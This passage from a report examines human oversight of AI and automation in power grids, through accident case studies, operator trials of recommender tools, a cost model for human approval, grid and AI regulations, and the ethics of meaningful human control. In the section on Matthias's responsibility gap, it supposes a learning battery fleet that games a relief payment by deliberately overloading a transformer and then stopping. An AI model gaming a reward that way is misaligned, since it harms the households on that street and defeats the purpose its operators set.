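The operator on duty had almost no way to tell that the reservoir was overfilling. His screen showed an acceptable water level, and nobody was at the reservoir to report otherwise. Backup probes should have stopped the pumps independently, but staff had set them higher than the lowest part of the wall, so the water spilled over before reaching them.

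Only the plant's engineers and managers had a real chance to prevent the accident. They learned that autumn that the pipes were loose, after water had gone over the wall once in September. They adjusted the control program to allow for the false readings and postponed the repair. The pipes then moved further, so the adjustment was no longer enough. Paying closer attention would not have helped the operator, because the reading he was watching was wrong. He needed another source of information, such as a camera, or an instruction not to fill the reservoir until somebody had fixed the sensors.

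### July 2021: a battery that sent no data

The Victorian Big Battery is a 300 MW installation near Geelong, Australia, made up of Tesla battery units the size of shipping containers. On 30 July 2021, while staff were still testing the installation, one unit caught fire and the flames spread to the one next to it, but nobody was hurt.

Energy Safe Victoria, the state's safety regulator, concluded that coolant had probably leaked and caused a short circuit in the unit's electronics. The heat then spread to the battery cells. A new unit took 24 hours to connect fully to the monitoring system, but staff had switched this one off with a key after 13. Turning the key also stopped alarms from reaching the operators and disabled some of the unit's protection.

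Switching off the idle battery left energy in its cells and removed the means of detecting a fault, even though it seemed cautious. The remote operators couldn't see the temperature rise, so they had nothing to decide until the fire had started. Tesla later cut the connection time to one hour and changed the software so that the protection would stay on regardless of the key's position.

None of these failures involved modern AI, and three accidents can't show how often supervision fails. Investigators also don't write long reports when an operator spots a problem and fixes it. The accidents do show that supervision can fail for reasons other than inattention. More careful watching might have helped in Ohio, but the data were wrong at Taum Sauk and never arrived in Victoria.

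### A recommender and one engineer

The main trials of grid tools have not measured how often operators catch bad advice. To measure this, researchers would have to include some bad advice in a trial and count how often operators reject it, as well as how often they reject good advice.

| Trial | Participants | What the researchers measured | Was there a measured rate of catching bad advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
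| Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) recommender, 2022 | One engineer | Time, changes to the grid, remaining violations, heart activity, workload and trust | No |
| TenneT's GridOptions, 2025 | All eight users, three of them for workload and usability | Ability to use the tool, workload, usability and trust | No |
| Competition for AI agents, 2021 | No human operators | How well software ran a grid and warned of its own failures | No |
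| PNNL operator training, reported in 2026 | Operators from four utilities | Understanding of simulated grid events | No, as there was no AI recommender |

*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at PNNL of ACAT, a neural network that recommends ways to prevent the overloads or abnormal voltage that losing a line or transformer would cause. The only participant solved seven problems on a simulated grid. He solved each problem once with ACAT, and without it he solved four of them once and three twice. He wore a chest harness that recorded his heartbeat, because the interval between beats tends to vary less under mental strain. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes him as a power-systems researcher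 with experience of real control rooms.

He was slower with ACAT than on his first attempt without it for four problems, and faster for three. He solved one of those three immediately from memory. On a problem involving a lost transformer, he took about 15 minutes with ACAT and 8 without, but the solution he found with it changed the grid only half as much. That isn't clear evidence that ACAT helped, because he had already solved the same problem without it.

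The participant often ignored ACAT's advice. In five of the seven problems, he rated every aspect of trust lower for ACAT than for the written procedures. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, while operators know substations by name. It also too often recommended cutting off customers, and he solved every problem without cutting any off.

This is the closest the trial came to testing whether a person can catch bad advice. But someone who ignores most recommendations will avoid many bad ones even if he is poor at recognising them. The researchers would have needed to know which recommendations were good and whether he accepted those more often than the bad ones.

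He also made his own mistake on one problem. He used the practice screen to find a set of actions that removed every violation, but carried out only some of them on the simulated live grid, confident that they would be enough, and left a violation in place. ACAT was available in that run but could not stop him. Checking the person's final action could be as useful as checking the software's advice.

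### Eight operators at TenneT

In TenneT's test of its GridOptions tool, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*) watched all eight of the tool's users, who were senior operators, complete 11 steps with it in the control room. All eight finished. Four needed no help, two asked a question near the end, and two needed help more often. The average score was 90 out of 100 for completing the steps and 69 for trust.

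Three of the operators returned for a freer test, in which the researchers recorded how they used the tool. The researchers had chosen two of the three because they did so well in the first test. The operators rated workload at zero on a scale of 0 to 100 and usability at about 92. These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about a busy night in the control room.

Viebahn and colleagues point out that they never gave the operators a case where the AI's answer was less than ideal. Completing a step therefore showed that an operator could find the right table or open the right view, but not that he could recognise a poor recommendation. The researchers also noticed that operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing, which shows exactly which switches to operate, because they already knew the answer. Their experience probably made this safe in the test, but if the tool proposed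 an unusual switching action that looked familiar in the summary, an operator might need the drawing to notice the difference.

### A competition with an attention budget

*Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) argued that the existing form of supervision couldn't reasonably scale further. An AI agent could reduce the need for constant supervision by warning people when it is about to fail. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that rewarded agents for asking for help at the right time.

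The competition attracted 100 participants in 2021. Their agents ran a simulated grid for up to a week in each of 24 scenarios, while an opponent disconnected a line about once a day. Agents could raise an alarm for one of three regions, but only if they had enough of the operator's attention left:

- an alarm used one unit of attention
- attention recovered at 1.5 units a day, up to a maximum of three

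An agent could therefore raise three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait 16 hours for another full unit. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before the grid failed. The ideal was 35 minutes, which the organisers thought would give a person time to study the problem. Agents lost points for failing without a valid warning and earned fewer points for naming the wrong region.

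The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Their scores imply that only one of those nine warnings named the right region.

The winner also raised many alarms that didn't precede a failure. It averaged 0.63 alarms a day over roughly 130 simulated days, or about 80 alarms, and gave useful warning of five failures. Some of the other alarms may have marked real danger that the agent then handled itself, but an operator would still have had to respond to them without knowing which mattered.

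In a separate experiment, the researchers added the same simple alarm rule to two agents, one that did nothing to control the grid and one that was a much more capable controller. The rule gave useful warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios for the passive agent but only 10 for the capable one. Improving the rule raised these figures to 21 and 13. The passive agent failed for obvious reasons, such as an overload that it left alone. The capable agent corrected many overloads, so alarms about those were unnecessary, and its remaining failures had more complicated causes. This is a small example of the problem Bainbridge described, in which a controller's failures can become harder to anticipate as the controller improves.

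No people took part as operators, so the attention budget is an assumption. The simulated operator recovers from a false alarm exactly as she does from a useful alarm. A real person might start ignoring an agent after ten false alarms, or give it more attention after it prevented one blackout.

### Operator trials in 2025 and 2026

More recent work at PNNL measures what operators understand and do. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes simulation training for staff from four utilities. A trainer asked them what had changed on the grid, what it meant and what would happen next, then rated their answers from 1 to 5. The researchers found that these ratings missed some of the operators' thinking, because operators moved quickly from understanding a problem to planning a response. Staff who rotated between workstations found alarms harder to manage.

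The team is now developing a critical-thinking course. It plans to record which displays an operator opens after an event and compare them with an ideal sequence:

content accuracy = correct displays opened ÷ (correct displays opened + unnecessary displays opened + correct displays missed)

If the ideal sequence has five displays and an operator opens four of them, misses one and opens an unnecessary one, her score is 4 ÷ (4 + 1 + 1), or 67%. If the exercise included an AI recommender, a similar record could show whether she opened the display that would have revealed a bad recommendation. Fallon also describes training in which operators study an AI tool's correct and incorrect answers to learn where it makes mistakes.

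By September 2025, the AI4REALNET project had developed software that simulates failures and cyberattacks for its tests, but CORDIS reports no results from operators up to that date.

### When is approval worth having?

Without a measured catch rate, a company can still work out how good its operators would need to be. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and one is bad. The operator catches 70% of bad recommendations and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. On average, she prevents 0.7 bad actions and rejects 4.95 good ones. Approval therefore pays if

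0.7 × cost of a bad action > 4.95 × cost of rejecting a good one

The operator wrongly rejects 4.95 good recommendations for every 0.7 bad ones she catches, a ratio of about 7.1 to 1. About seven out of eight of her rejections will therefore be mistakes, even though she is fairly good at the job, because she sees many more good recommendations than bad ones. Her rejections prevent more harm than they cause only if a bad action does more than about seven times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a good one.

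For example, each time she rejects a good switching action, the company might pay a power station €2,000 to relieve the line instead. Requiring her approval then saves money if a bad action would cost more than about €14,100. If her time for all 100 checks costs another €500, that threshold rises to about €14,900. A mistake that blacks out a town would cost far more, and a mistake with one home battery far less.

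| Bad recommendations | Bad ones caught | Good ones rejected | How many times more a bad action must cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70% | 5% | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 5% | 17 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 70% | 5% | 71 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30% | 5% | 167 |
| 1 in 100 | 100%, because she rejects everything | 100% | 99 |
| 1 in 100 | None, because she approves everything | None | Approval never pays |

Better software makes human approval less worthwhile unless the possible damage is very large. It may also make the operator less careful, which reduces the benefit further. If she presses "OK" every time, her approval has no value, although the company's records will still list a human approval for every action.

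The average catch rate can also hide errors that the operator has no chance of noticing. Suppose half of the bad recommendations come from wrong measurements that she also sees, as happened at Taum Sauk. If she catches none of those and 70% of the others, her overall rate is 35%, and a bad action has to do 14 times as much harm for requiring her approval to be worthwhile.

A company could make her approval more useful by asking her to review fewer recommendations. If it sent her only the 20 riskiest, and the bad one was always among them, she would wrongly reject only 0.95 good ones on average. Requiring her approval would then be worthwhile if a bad action did at least about 1.4 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a good one. But she would never see a bad recommendation that the company had classed as safe.

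The 70% and 5% in these examples are invented. To estimate a catch rate of around 70% to within 10 percentage points, researchers would need about 80 bad recommendations, or ten for each of TenneT's eight users. If one recommendation in 100 was bad, as in the example, each operator would have to review 1,000 recommendations. Including bad ones more often would save time, but operators would come to expect them and might catch more than they would in ordinary work. A trial with too many errors would still provide better evidence than one with none.

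### Should companies measure performance or awareness?

Lew and colleagues argue that companies should judge operations by system performance rather than situation awareness. They make this argument mainly for microreactors, not gigawatt-scale plants. NERC wants the operator to have the final input into decisions that involve AI.

There is a good case for measuring performance, because customers need a reliable supply whether or not operators can describe every line on the grid. A company that measures only awareness might pay people to watch screens when better sensors or automatic protection would prevent more accidents. Fallon also found that awareness ratings missed part of how operators think, which is another reason not to rely on them alone.

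Good performance can conceal poor supervision for a long time. The Taum Sauk plant kept storing and producing power for weeks with loose sensors, so its operators saw no reason in its output to stop. Serious accidents are also too rare to provide much data. If a plant has one every ten years on average, it has about a 61% chance of getting through the next five years without one. A plant with twice the accident rate still has a 37% chance, so five years without an accident would do little to show which plant is safer.

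NERC's position protects against software errors that an operator can recognise and has time to correct. It doesn't help an operator who has no reliable information, as the three accidents show. FirstEnergy's operators already had the final say over their grid, but they didn't know that their alarms had failed, and a rule confirming their authority would not have changed that.

System performance is the right goal, but it's a poor measure of whether an operator could rescue the system if it failed. To find that out, a company has to test the operator. It could include an unannounced alarm failure in a simulator exercise and time how long she takes to notice, or include a few bad recommendations and count how many she rejects. It would also need to count the good recommendations she rejects, because otherwise an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

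## What human oversight do laws and grid rules require?

Laws regulate who may give orders, what training operators need, what equipment must be able to do and which data companies must share, but they don't yet require grid companies to measure how often their operators catch bad advice. Most of these rules date from a time when people in large power stations and control rooms made the important decisions, so they require much less of a company that controls thousands of home batteries.

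### European control rooms

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its most detailed duties on AI systems it calls high-risk. These include systems meant as safety components in managing and operating the electricity supply. Article 3 defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

The Act covers software that infers how to produce its output, as a trained neural network does. It generally doesn't cover a relay or droop controller that only follows a rule engineers wrote, so it doesn't affect most of the fast automatic controls on today's grid.

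For high-risk systems, Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate for the risk and the situation, the people in charge of it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
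- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. A congestion controller could relieve an overloaded line by itself, provided an engineer could follow what it was doing and stop it. A large fleet of batteries would usually have to stop gradually to reach a "safe state".

A company that uses a high-risk system also has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority under Article 26. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the company can take on the maker's duties too if it uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose. For example, a network company might connect an ordinary language model to its alarms and rely on it to detect dangerous faults. The company would then have to assess the system's risks,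 document the system and declare that it complies with the Act.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). One reason was a lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that makers can follow to be presumed compliant. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, reports that only one had appeared by October 2026. That standard covers quality management, so makers still have none for human oversight.

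Lawyers disagree about the cut-off date for exempting high-risk systems already in use. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) says systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. Slaughter and May's *guidelines on how to comply with high risk ai finally published* says the cut-off is still 2 August 2026. If a private grid company introduces a high-risk system in March 2027, the system could be exempt for years under the first reading but would have to comply that December under the second.

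### Is an advisory tool a safety component?

In May 2026, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) proposed a narrow definition of a safety component. An AI system qualifies only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting a dangerous condition or triggering a safe stop. Tools that only inform people or optimise cost and efficiency don't qualify. The assessment should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

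The draft applies only to companies that their government has formally identified as critical. Germany has more than 800 local network companies, and a small one without this status could use the same software as a large one but have none of the high-risk duties.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples, classifies several electricity tools. The table also includes three tools that the page doesn't name, each with its most likely classification under the draft.

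| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | No | Other systems handle the safety functions |
| Forecast of grid imbalances | No | No direct link to harm, even though an error could affect stability |
| Warning of a possible outage | No | The operator decides what to do, and other safeguards exist |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions about load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
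| Battery bidding software | Not named, probably no | It optimises income |
| Recommendations for relieving overloads, as in GridOptions | Not named, arguable | The operator acts, but the decision concerns load distribution |
| An AI controller that relieves dangerous overloads by itself | Not named, probably yes | It directly prevents damage, though backup protection could change the answer |

These categories are hard to tell apart. The same page of examples excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data "so that they are checked by the human operator", because it only enriches the operator's decision. But a system that supports decisions about grid stability also enriches those decisions. A supplier might be able to change a product's legal status by describing its purpose differently.

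The draft also seems narrower than the Act, whose definition includes components that endanger people if they fail. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that this part of the definition can cover software meant only to make a household gas appliance more efficient, since a failure could produce carbon monoxide. For infrastructure, the Commission wants the system itself to perform a protective function. A dispatch program that could black out a city by mistake might therefore not count as high-risk, because its purpose is to save money. A court could disagree, since the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

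If the final version keeps the draft's approach, Article 14 will not cover many of the tools for which its warning about automation bias is most useful. The Commission reasons, correctly, that a false warning creates no outage by itself, but this doesn't address the case where staff have come to depend on the software and it misses an outage.

### North American control rooms

North American grid rules regulate human operators more than software. NERC writes reliability standards, which become enforceable in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. PER-003 requires transmission operators, balancing authorities and reliability coordinators to staff their real-time operating positions with NERC-certified people. PER-005 requires them to train those people for the tasks they perform. Companies responsible for the most critical grid limits must also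 provide emergency training on a simulator or similar technology.

The standards also give these operators power over other companies. Under TOP-001, a transmission operator must act to keep its area reliable, either directly or by issuing operating instructions. Generator operators and local network companies in the area must comply unless they physically cannot or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements.

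Another standard, TOP-010, addresses the kind of failure that left FirstEnergy's operators without alarms in 2003. It requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to have a monitor that notifies staff when the alarm processor fails and a process for dealing with poor-quality real-time data.

Remedial action schemes automatically disconnect generation or demand after a failure. NERC requires a reliability coordinator to review each new scheme before it goes into service, and planners to evaluate it again about every five years.

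None of these standards limits how many decisions a company may hand to AI. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, which implies that a person gives it. If software sent new targets directly to power stations, as automatic generation control already does, the company would remain responsible for reliability, but the standards wouldn't require a certified operator to approve each target.

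NERC's 2024 white paper on AI recommends that the operator have the final input, but this is only advice, so a company can't be fined for ignoring it. The most specific government guidance on the subject, also non-binding, is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from six other countries published in December 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment in places such as power stations and substations.

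The guidance advises companies to keep people involved in important decisions, to preserve the manual skills they would need if the AI failed, and not to let language models make safety decisions. It also recommends sending data out of the control network to an AI system, so that the AI doesn't need a permanent connection into the network. An attacker who took over the AI could still make it give bad advice but would have no direct route to the switches. An alarm assistant can work this way, but a program that controls batteries needs a way to send commands back, which its designers would have to secure separately.

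### Companies that control household devices

FERC's Order 2222, issued in 2020, deals mainly with opening US wholesale markets to aggregators. Market operators must accept fleets as small as 100 kW, such as twenty 5 kW batteries. They must also set rules for metering and communication, and let the local network company override a market instruction to keep its own network safe and reliable. An aggregator that fails to deliver because of an override can still face the market's usual penalty.

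The override lets a party outside the aggregator stop a harmful dispatch, though either a person or software can issue it. The order doesn't require the aggregator to employ a certified operator or to keep anyone on duty who can take over its fleet. Individual markets may set further conditions for taking part.

FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), issued in February, approved standards that require companies, including local network companies, to supply data for grid models. The models must cover small inverter-based resources that together have a material effect on the main grid. Planners must compare their models with the grid's actual behaviour at least every two years. This could help them find a shared setting like Germany's 50.2 Hz cut-off, but it doesn't give anyone a way to stop the devices.

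FERC also approved NERC's definition of a distributed energy resource, which covers generators and storage that can supply electricity to the grid. A home battery qualifies, but a water heater doesn't, because it can only change when it draws power. Order 2222 uses a broader definition that includes thermal storage and flexible demand. An aggregator can therefore sell the flexibility of 10,000 water heaters as a distributed energy resource, even though they don't qualify as one under the reliability standards.

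Whether NERC's standards apply to equipment depends partly on where it connects to the grid. A group of large inverters totalling 20 megavolt-amperes falls under the standards if it connects at a common point of 60 kilovolts or more. The 4,000 home batteries in the town with the overloaded line can supply about as much power, but they connect to local wires at 4,000 separate points, so this rule doesn't apply to them.

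Regulators are moving faster on data centres. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid of Dominion, a utility in Virginia, after a fault that protection equipment cleared as expected. *August 2026 NERC Update* (Henry, 2026) reports the event and describes draft standards for computing sites above 50 MW that connect at more than 100 kilovolts. The sites' owners would have to obey operating instructions. The companies running the sites would need a voice link between their staff and grid operators, a way to detect when that link failed, and training in receiving spoken instructions.

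FERC has asked for data-centre standards by the end of 2026. If the draft rules are adopted, a 50 MW data centre will need a person the control room can reach. A fleet of 10,000 home batteries can cause at least as large a change in power, but NERC hasn't proposed an equivalent duty for the fleet's aggregator.

Britain plans to regulate aggregators more directly. The Energy Act 2023 allows the government to license companies that control household load, and the government's 2025 plans pointed to licensing starting around 2027. The planned licence covers consumer protection, cybersecurity and grid stability. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would also place security duties on companies that control at least 300 MW through smart appliances, equivalent to about 60,000 batteries of 5 kW each. These measures could make an aggregator plan for software failures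 or attacks, but neither clearly requires it to have a person who can take over the fleet.

Britain's Grid Code normally requires large power stations to staff their control points at all times, so that the system operator can reach someone who can carry out an instruction. Regulators could adapt this rule for large aggregators without requiring anyone to watch individual batteries.

In Australia, companies that sell frequency services from home batteries must register with AEMO and meet its technical specification. The National Electricity Rules let them use either staff or electronic facilities to receive and act on instructions. From May 2027, aggregators can also volunteer groups of small devices for the five-minute dispatch process. AEMO will then have more control over how much power those groups supply, but an aggregator can still carry out the instructions entirely by software.

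Australia's national retail law mainly governs the sale of energy, so its protections may not apply when a company controls a household's battery without selling the household electricity. General consumer law still applies. The emergency backstop for rooftop solar doesn't include a general power to take over an aggregator's software.

An EU government could bring a large aggregator under stricter duties by identifying it as critical, because the EU directive on critical entities includes companies that provide aggregation, demand response or storage. Article 14 of the AI Act would then require effective human oversight of any AI the aggregator used as a safety component. The draft guidelines would probably exempt AI used only to decide when charging was cheapest, however many batteries the aggregator controlled.

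### Makers and owners of home devices

Connection standards regulate what a home device does to the grid. One such standard, IEEE 1547, becomes binding when a US state or utility adopts it. It sets rules on voltage and disturbances, and requires an inverter to have a communication port. On command, the inverter must be able to stop supplying power within two seconds and, normally, to reduce its output to a given limit within 30 seconds.

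The standard doesn't require the network company to connect anything to that port. It lets the manufacturer decide how its software sets charging times, whether the household can override them and how quickly an update reaches every device. An inverter that accepts commands only from its owner can therefore meet the same standard as one that accepts them from a manufacturer that can reach a million homes. Detailed cybersecurity advice is in a separate guide.

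The EU's 2016 connection code for generators applies to systems from 0.8 kW. Even the smallest, such as rooftop solar, must have an input that can make them stop producing within five seconds, but network companies decide what equipment is needed for remote operation. The code excludes batteries, so they have no common European requirement for a stop input, although national rules can cover them.

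Britain's 2021 regulations on smart charge points for electric cars require new charge points for homes and workplaces to come with default charging hours that avoid peak demand. The charge points must also apply a random delay of up to ten minutes when charging starts or changes, which protects the grid from simultaneous switching. The owner can change the default hours and override the delay. A similar rule for home batteries would need an exception for frequency response.

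The AI Act will add little for most of these products. According to Mondaq, smart-home appliances usually fall outside the high-risk category if they are meant for comfort or efficiency and their failure would only cause discomfort or higher bills. This test is reasonable for one thermostat, but it covers only the failure of the product itself, and a million thermostats may endanger the grid even when they all work as designed.

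From December 2027, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require makers of connected products to handle security flaws and provide updates. Where appropriate, devices must install security updates automatically by default. Automatic installation fixes flaws that attackers could use, but it also makes each update more likely to reach a whole fleet quickly. The Act doesn't require makers to update a fleet in stages.

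### Do the rules follow the risk classes?

The rules match Lew and colleagues' scale at both ends. A single home battery must meet technical limits but needs no supervisor. A large nuclear reactor in the United States must have a licensed operator at the controls whenever it is running. The requirements also depend on the type of equipment, not just its size. NERC's standards allow a company to run a large hydro plant remotely, as AmerenUE did at Taum Sauk.

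The rules differ most from the proposal in how they treat virtual power plants. Lew and colleagues want people to monitor these fleets and be able to take manual control, but none of the American, British or Australian rules for aggregators clearly requires this. Network companies can limit some fleets from outside, which may be enough to protect a cable, but usually only the aggregator can switch off faulty software or return the batteries to their owners' settings.

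Legal thresholds also miss devices that act together without a shared owner. Regulators count the power at one site, under one company or above a certain voltage. A common price signal, factory setting or software update can affect devices at many sites, under different companies and at different voltages. FERC's new data rules may help planners estimate the combined effect, but no general rule in these countries limits how much power one such signal or update can shift at once.

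The rules for control rooms require trained people, authority and, for high-risk AI in Europe from late 2027, a way to intervene. But they don't set a minimum rate at which those people must catch the software's mistakes.

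## When is a person really in charge?

In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators had full authority over their grid but did not know what was happening on it. A person can also know exactly why a line is overloading and have no power to relieve it. Lew and colleagues call effective oversight of the grid "a technical and philosophical challenge". The philosophical part is working out what a person needs to be in charge, beyond a job title and a way to stop the system.

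Whether a person is really in charge affects both who deserves blame and how safe the grid is. Marot and colleagues, who work for the French transmission operator RTE, think that human operators should remain responsible and that an AI assistant must keep it clear who is in charge. Holding operators responsible is fair only if they can understand and change what the software does.

### A transformer fails at 2 a.m.

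Suppose 80 homes share a street transformer that can supply 200 kW. The network company planned for 2 kW per home, or 160 kW in total, because homes rarely all use a lot of power at once. Since then, 50 households have bought 5 kW batteries and joined the same aggregator, which runs 10,000 batteries. The network company approved each battery separately, and each was well within what a single home may draw.

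In summer, electricity is cheapest from 1 to 3 a.m., so the aggregator's software charges the whole fleet then. The load on the transformer is

other demand + battery charging = 70 + (50 × 5) = 320 kW

The load is 60% more than the transformer's rating. The company chose the fuse to interrupt short circuits, so it doesn't blow. After several weeks of warm nights, the transformer overheats and fails at 2 a.m. All 80 homes lose their normal supply until the afternoon. One belongs to a man who sleeps with an electric breathing machine and has no battery.

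Nobody broke a rule. The households chose the "lowest bill" setting, and the aggregator's operator kept every battery within the limit for its home. The developer wrote the program that the aggregator had ordered, and the network company followed its planning rule. A random delay of up to ten minutes wouldn't have helped, because each battery charges for two hours and the charging times would still have overlapped.

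### Does the fleet respond to the right reasons?

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments wanted people to keep control over the use of force. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define such control precisely enough for engineers to design for it, in civilian systems as well as weapons.

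In their theory of moral responsibility, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that a person controls an action if the process behind it would respond to strong reasons to act differently, and if that process is her own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see strong reasons to go outside and help an injured neighbour but be unable to do it, so his behaviour doesn't respond to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to machines that people act through.

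The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The system must also respond properly if circumstances change, so good results so far aren't enough. For example, a program that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs was actually detecting the snow behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

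An engineer can test the battery fleet by changing one circumstance at a time. If the cheap hours moved to 4 a.m., the software would charge the batteries then. If a household wanted to keep more charge for power cuts, the software would adjust for that too. But if the transformer were already at its limit, the software would charge the batteries as before. Nobody noticed that it ignored the transformer while the street had only a few batteries. Similarly, nobody would notice that a wolf detector was relying on snow in the background until it was shown a husky in the snow.

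Whether the fleet fails the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human, and they could be those of a user, a designer or a lawmaker. The fleet passes if only the households' and the aggregator's wish for cheap electricity counts, but fails if the neighbours' need for a working supply also counts.

They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. For example, a commander who knowingly used a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war would be in control of the weapon and guilty of the attack. Engineers therefore can't use the tracking condition to judge whether the fleet's behaviour is acceptable, but it helps them decide what to simulate before the first household joins.

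People can meet the condition even if no one is awake at 2 a.m., because they can control a system through rules they chose much earlier, as engineers do when they set a governor's droop. They can also control it by changing its surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, a 400 kW transformer for the street would let the software charge all 50 batteries at once without causing harm.

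### Can anyone answer for the failure?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also have a tracing condition. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink. Similarly, they want to be able to trace what a machine does back to at least one person who helped design or use it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may justly hold her responsible for those effects.

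The same person has to understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both requirements, so nobody is really in charge of the weapon.

Much the same happens in the transformer case:

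- The household knows it chose the lowest bill. It has no way of knowing the transformer's rating, or that 49 neighbours made the same choice.
- The aggregator's operator accepts responsibility for the fleet but wrongly believes that the limit for each home also protects the street.
- The developer knows that her program takes no account of local wires. She assumes that network companies protect their own equipment.
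- The network company's planner knows the transformer's rating and accepts responsibility for it. She doesn't know that one program controls all 50 batteries.

The planner comes closest to meeting both requirements, but whether she does depends on what "in a position to understand" means. She could have added up the approvals, found 250 kW of batteries and asked who controlled them. But if being able to find out is enough, almost any accident will have a responsible person. A fairer standard would be that she had some reason to ask. She probably did, since Germany's 50.2 Hz problem had shown years earlier that small devices with the same setting can act together.

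Responsibility can also move from the operator to the designer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who normally has to defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. He has a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible. The aggregator's operator should likewise find out before her first night shift whether she can detect an overloaded street and stop its batteries. If her screen shows only the fleet's total of 50 MW, and nobody has told her what that leaves out, much of the responsibility lies with the people who designed or ordered it.

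### Matthias's responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because she can predict and control what it does. If a machine keeps changing its own rules as it learns, she may be unable to do either, so Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame her. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines responsibility gaps more broadly, as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

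The transformer case doesn't depend on learning. "Charge in the two cheapest hours" is a simple rule, and anyone who had both the fleet's schedule and the transformer's rating could have predicted the overload. The two companies had this information between them but hadn't shared it, which is an easier problem to fix than the one Matthias described.

A different battery fleet could come closer to his problem. Suppose its software learns by trial and error to make money, and the network company starts paying for batteries to relieve overloaded transformers. The software might learn to overload a street's transformer at 1 a.m. and earn a payment for stopping at 1:30. Nobody wrote that strategy, and the developer may not have expected it.

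Tracing still offers a partial answer. The aggregator chose to let the software experiment without limiting what it could do to local wires, much as the driver chose to drink. People who design markets know that traders exploit badly written payment rules, so the aggregator should have expected that kind of problem even if it couldn't predict the exact strategy. If the software did something nobody had reason to expect, this answer would be much weaker, and some of Matthias's gap would remain.

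### Four conditions for a supervisor

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a supervisor is effective only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the situation and her options. She also needs the self-control to choose an action and carry it out. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning she wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

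In their view, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and one who meets all four is also effective.

| Party | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Over 5 of the 320 kW | Doesn't know about the transformer | Asleep at 2 a.m. | Wants a low bill and means no harm |
| Aggregator's operator | Can stop the whole fleet | Sees the fleet's total but not the street's | Awake, but on a long, dull night shift | Her bonus depends on trading profits |
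| Software developer | Could have added a street limit | Knows the program but not the transformer | Had months to decide | Wants to deliver what the aggregator ordered |
| Network company's planner | Could have limited charging or ordered a larger transformer | Knows the transformer but not the shared program | Had months to decide | Wants to protect the transformer and keep costs down |

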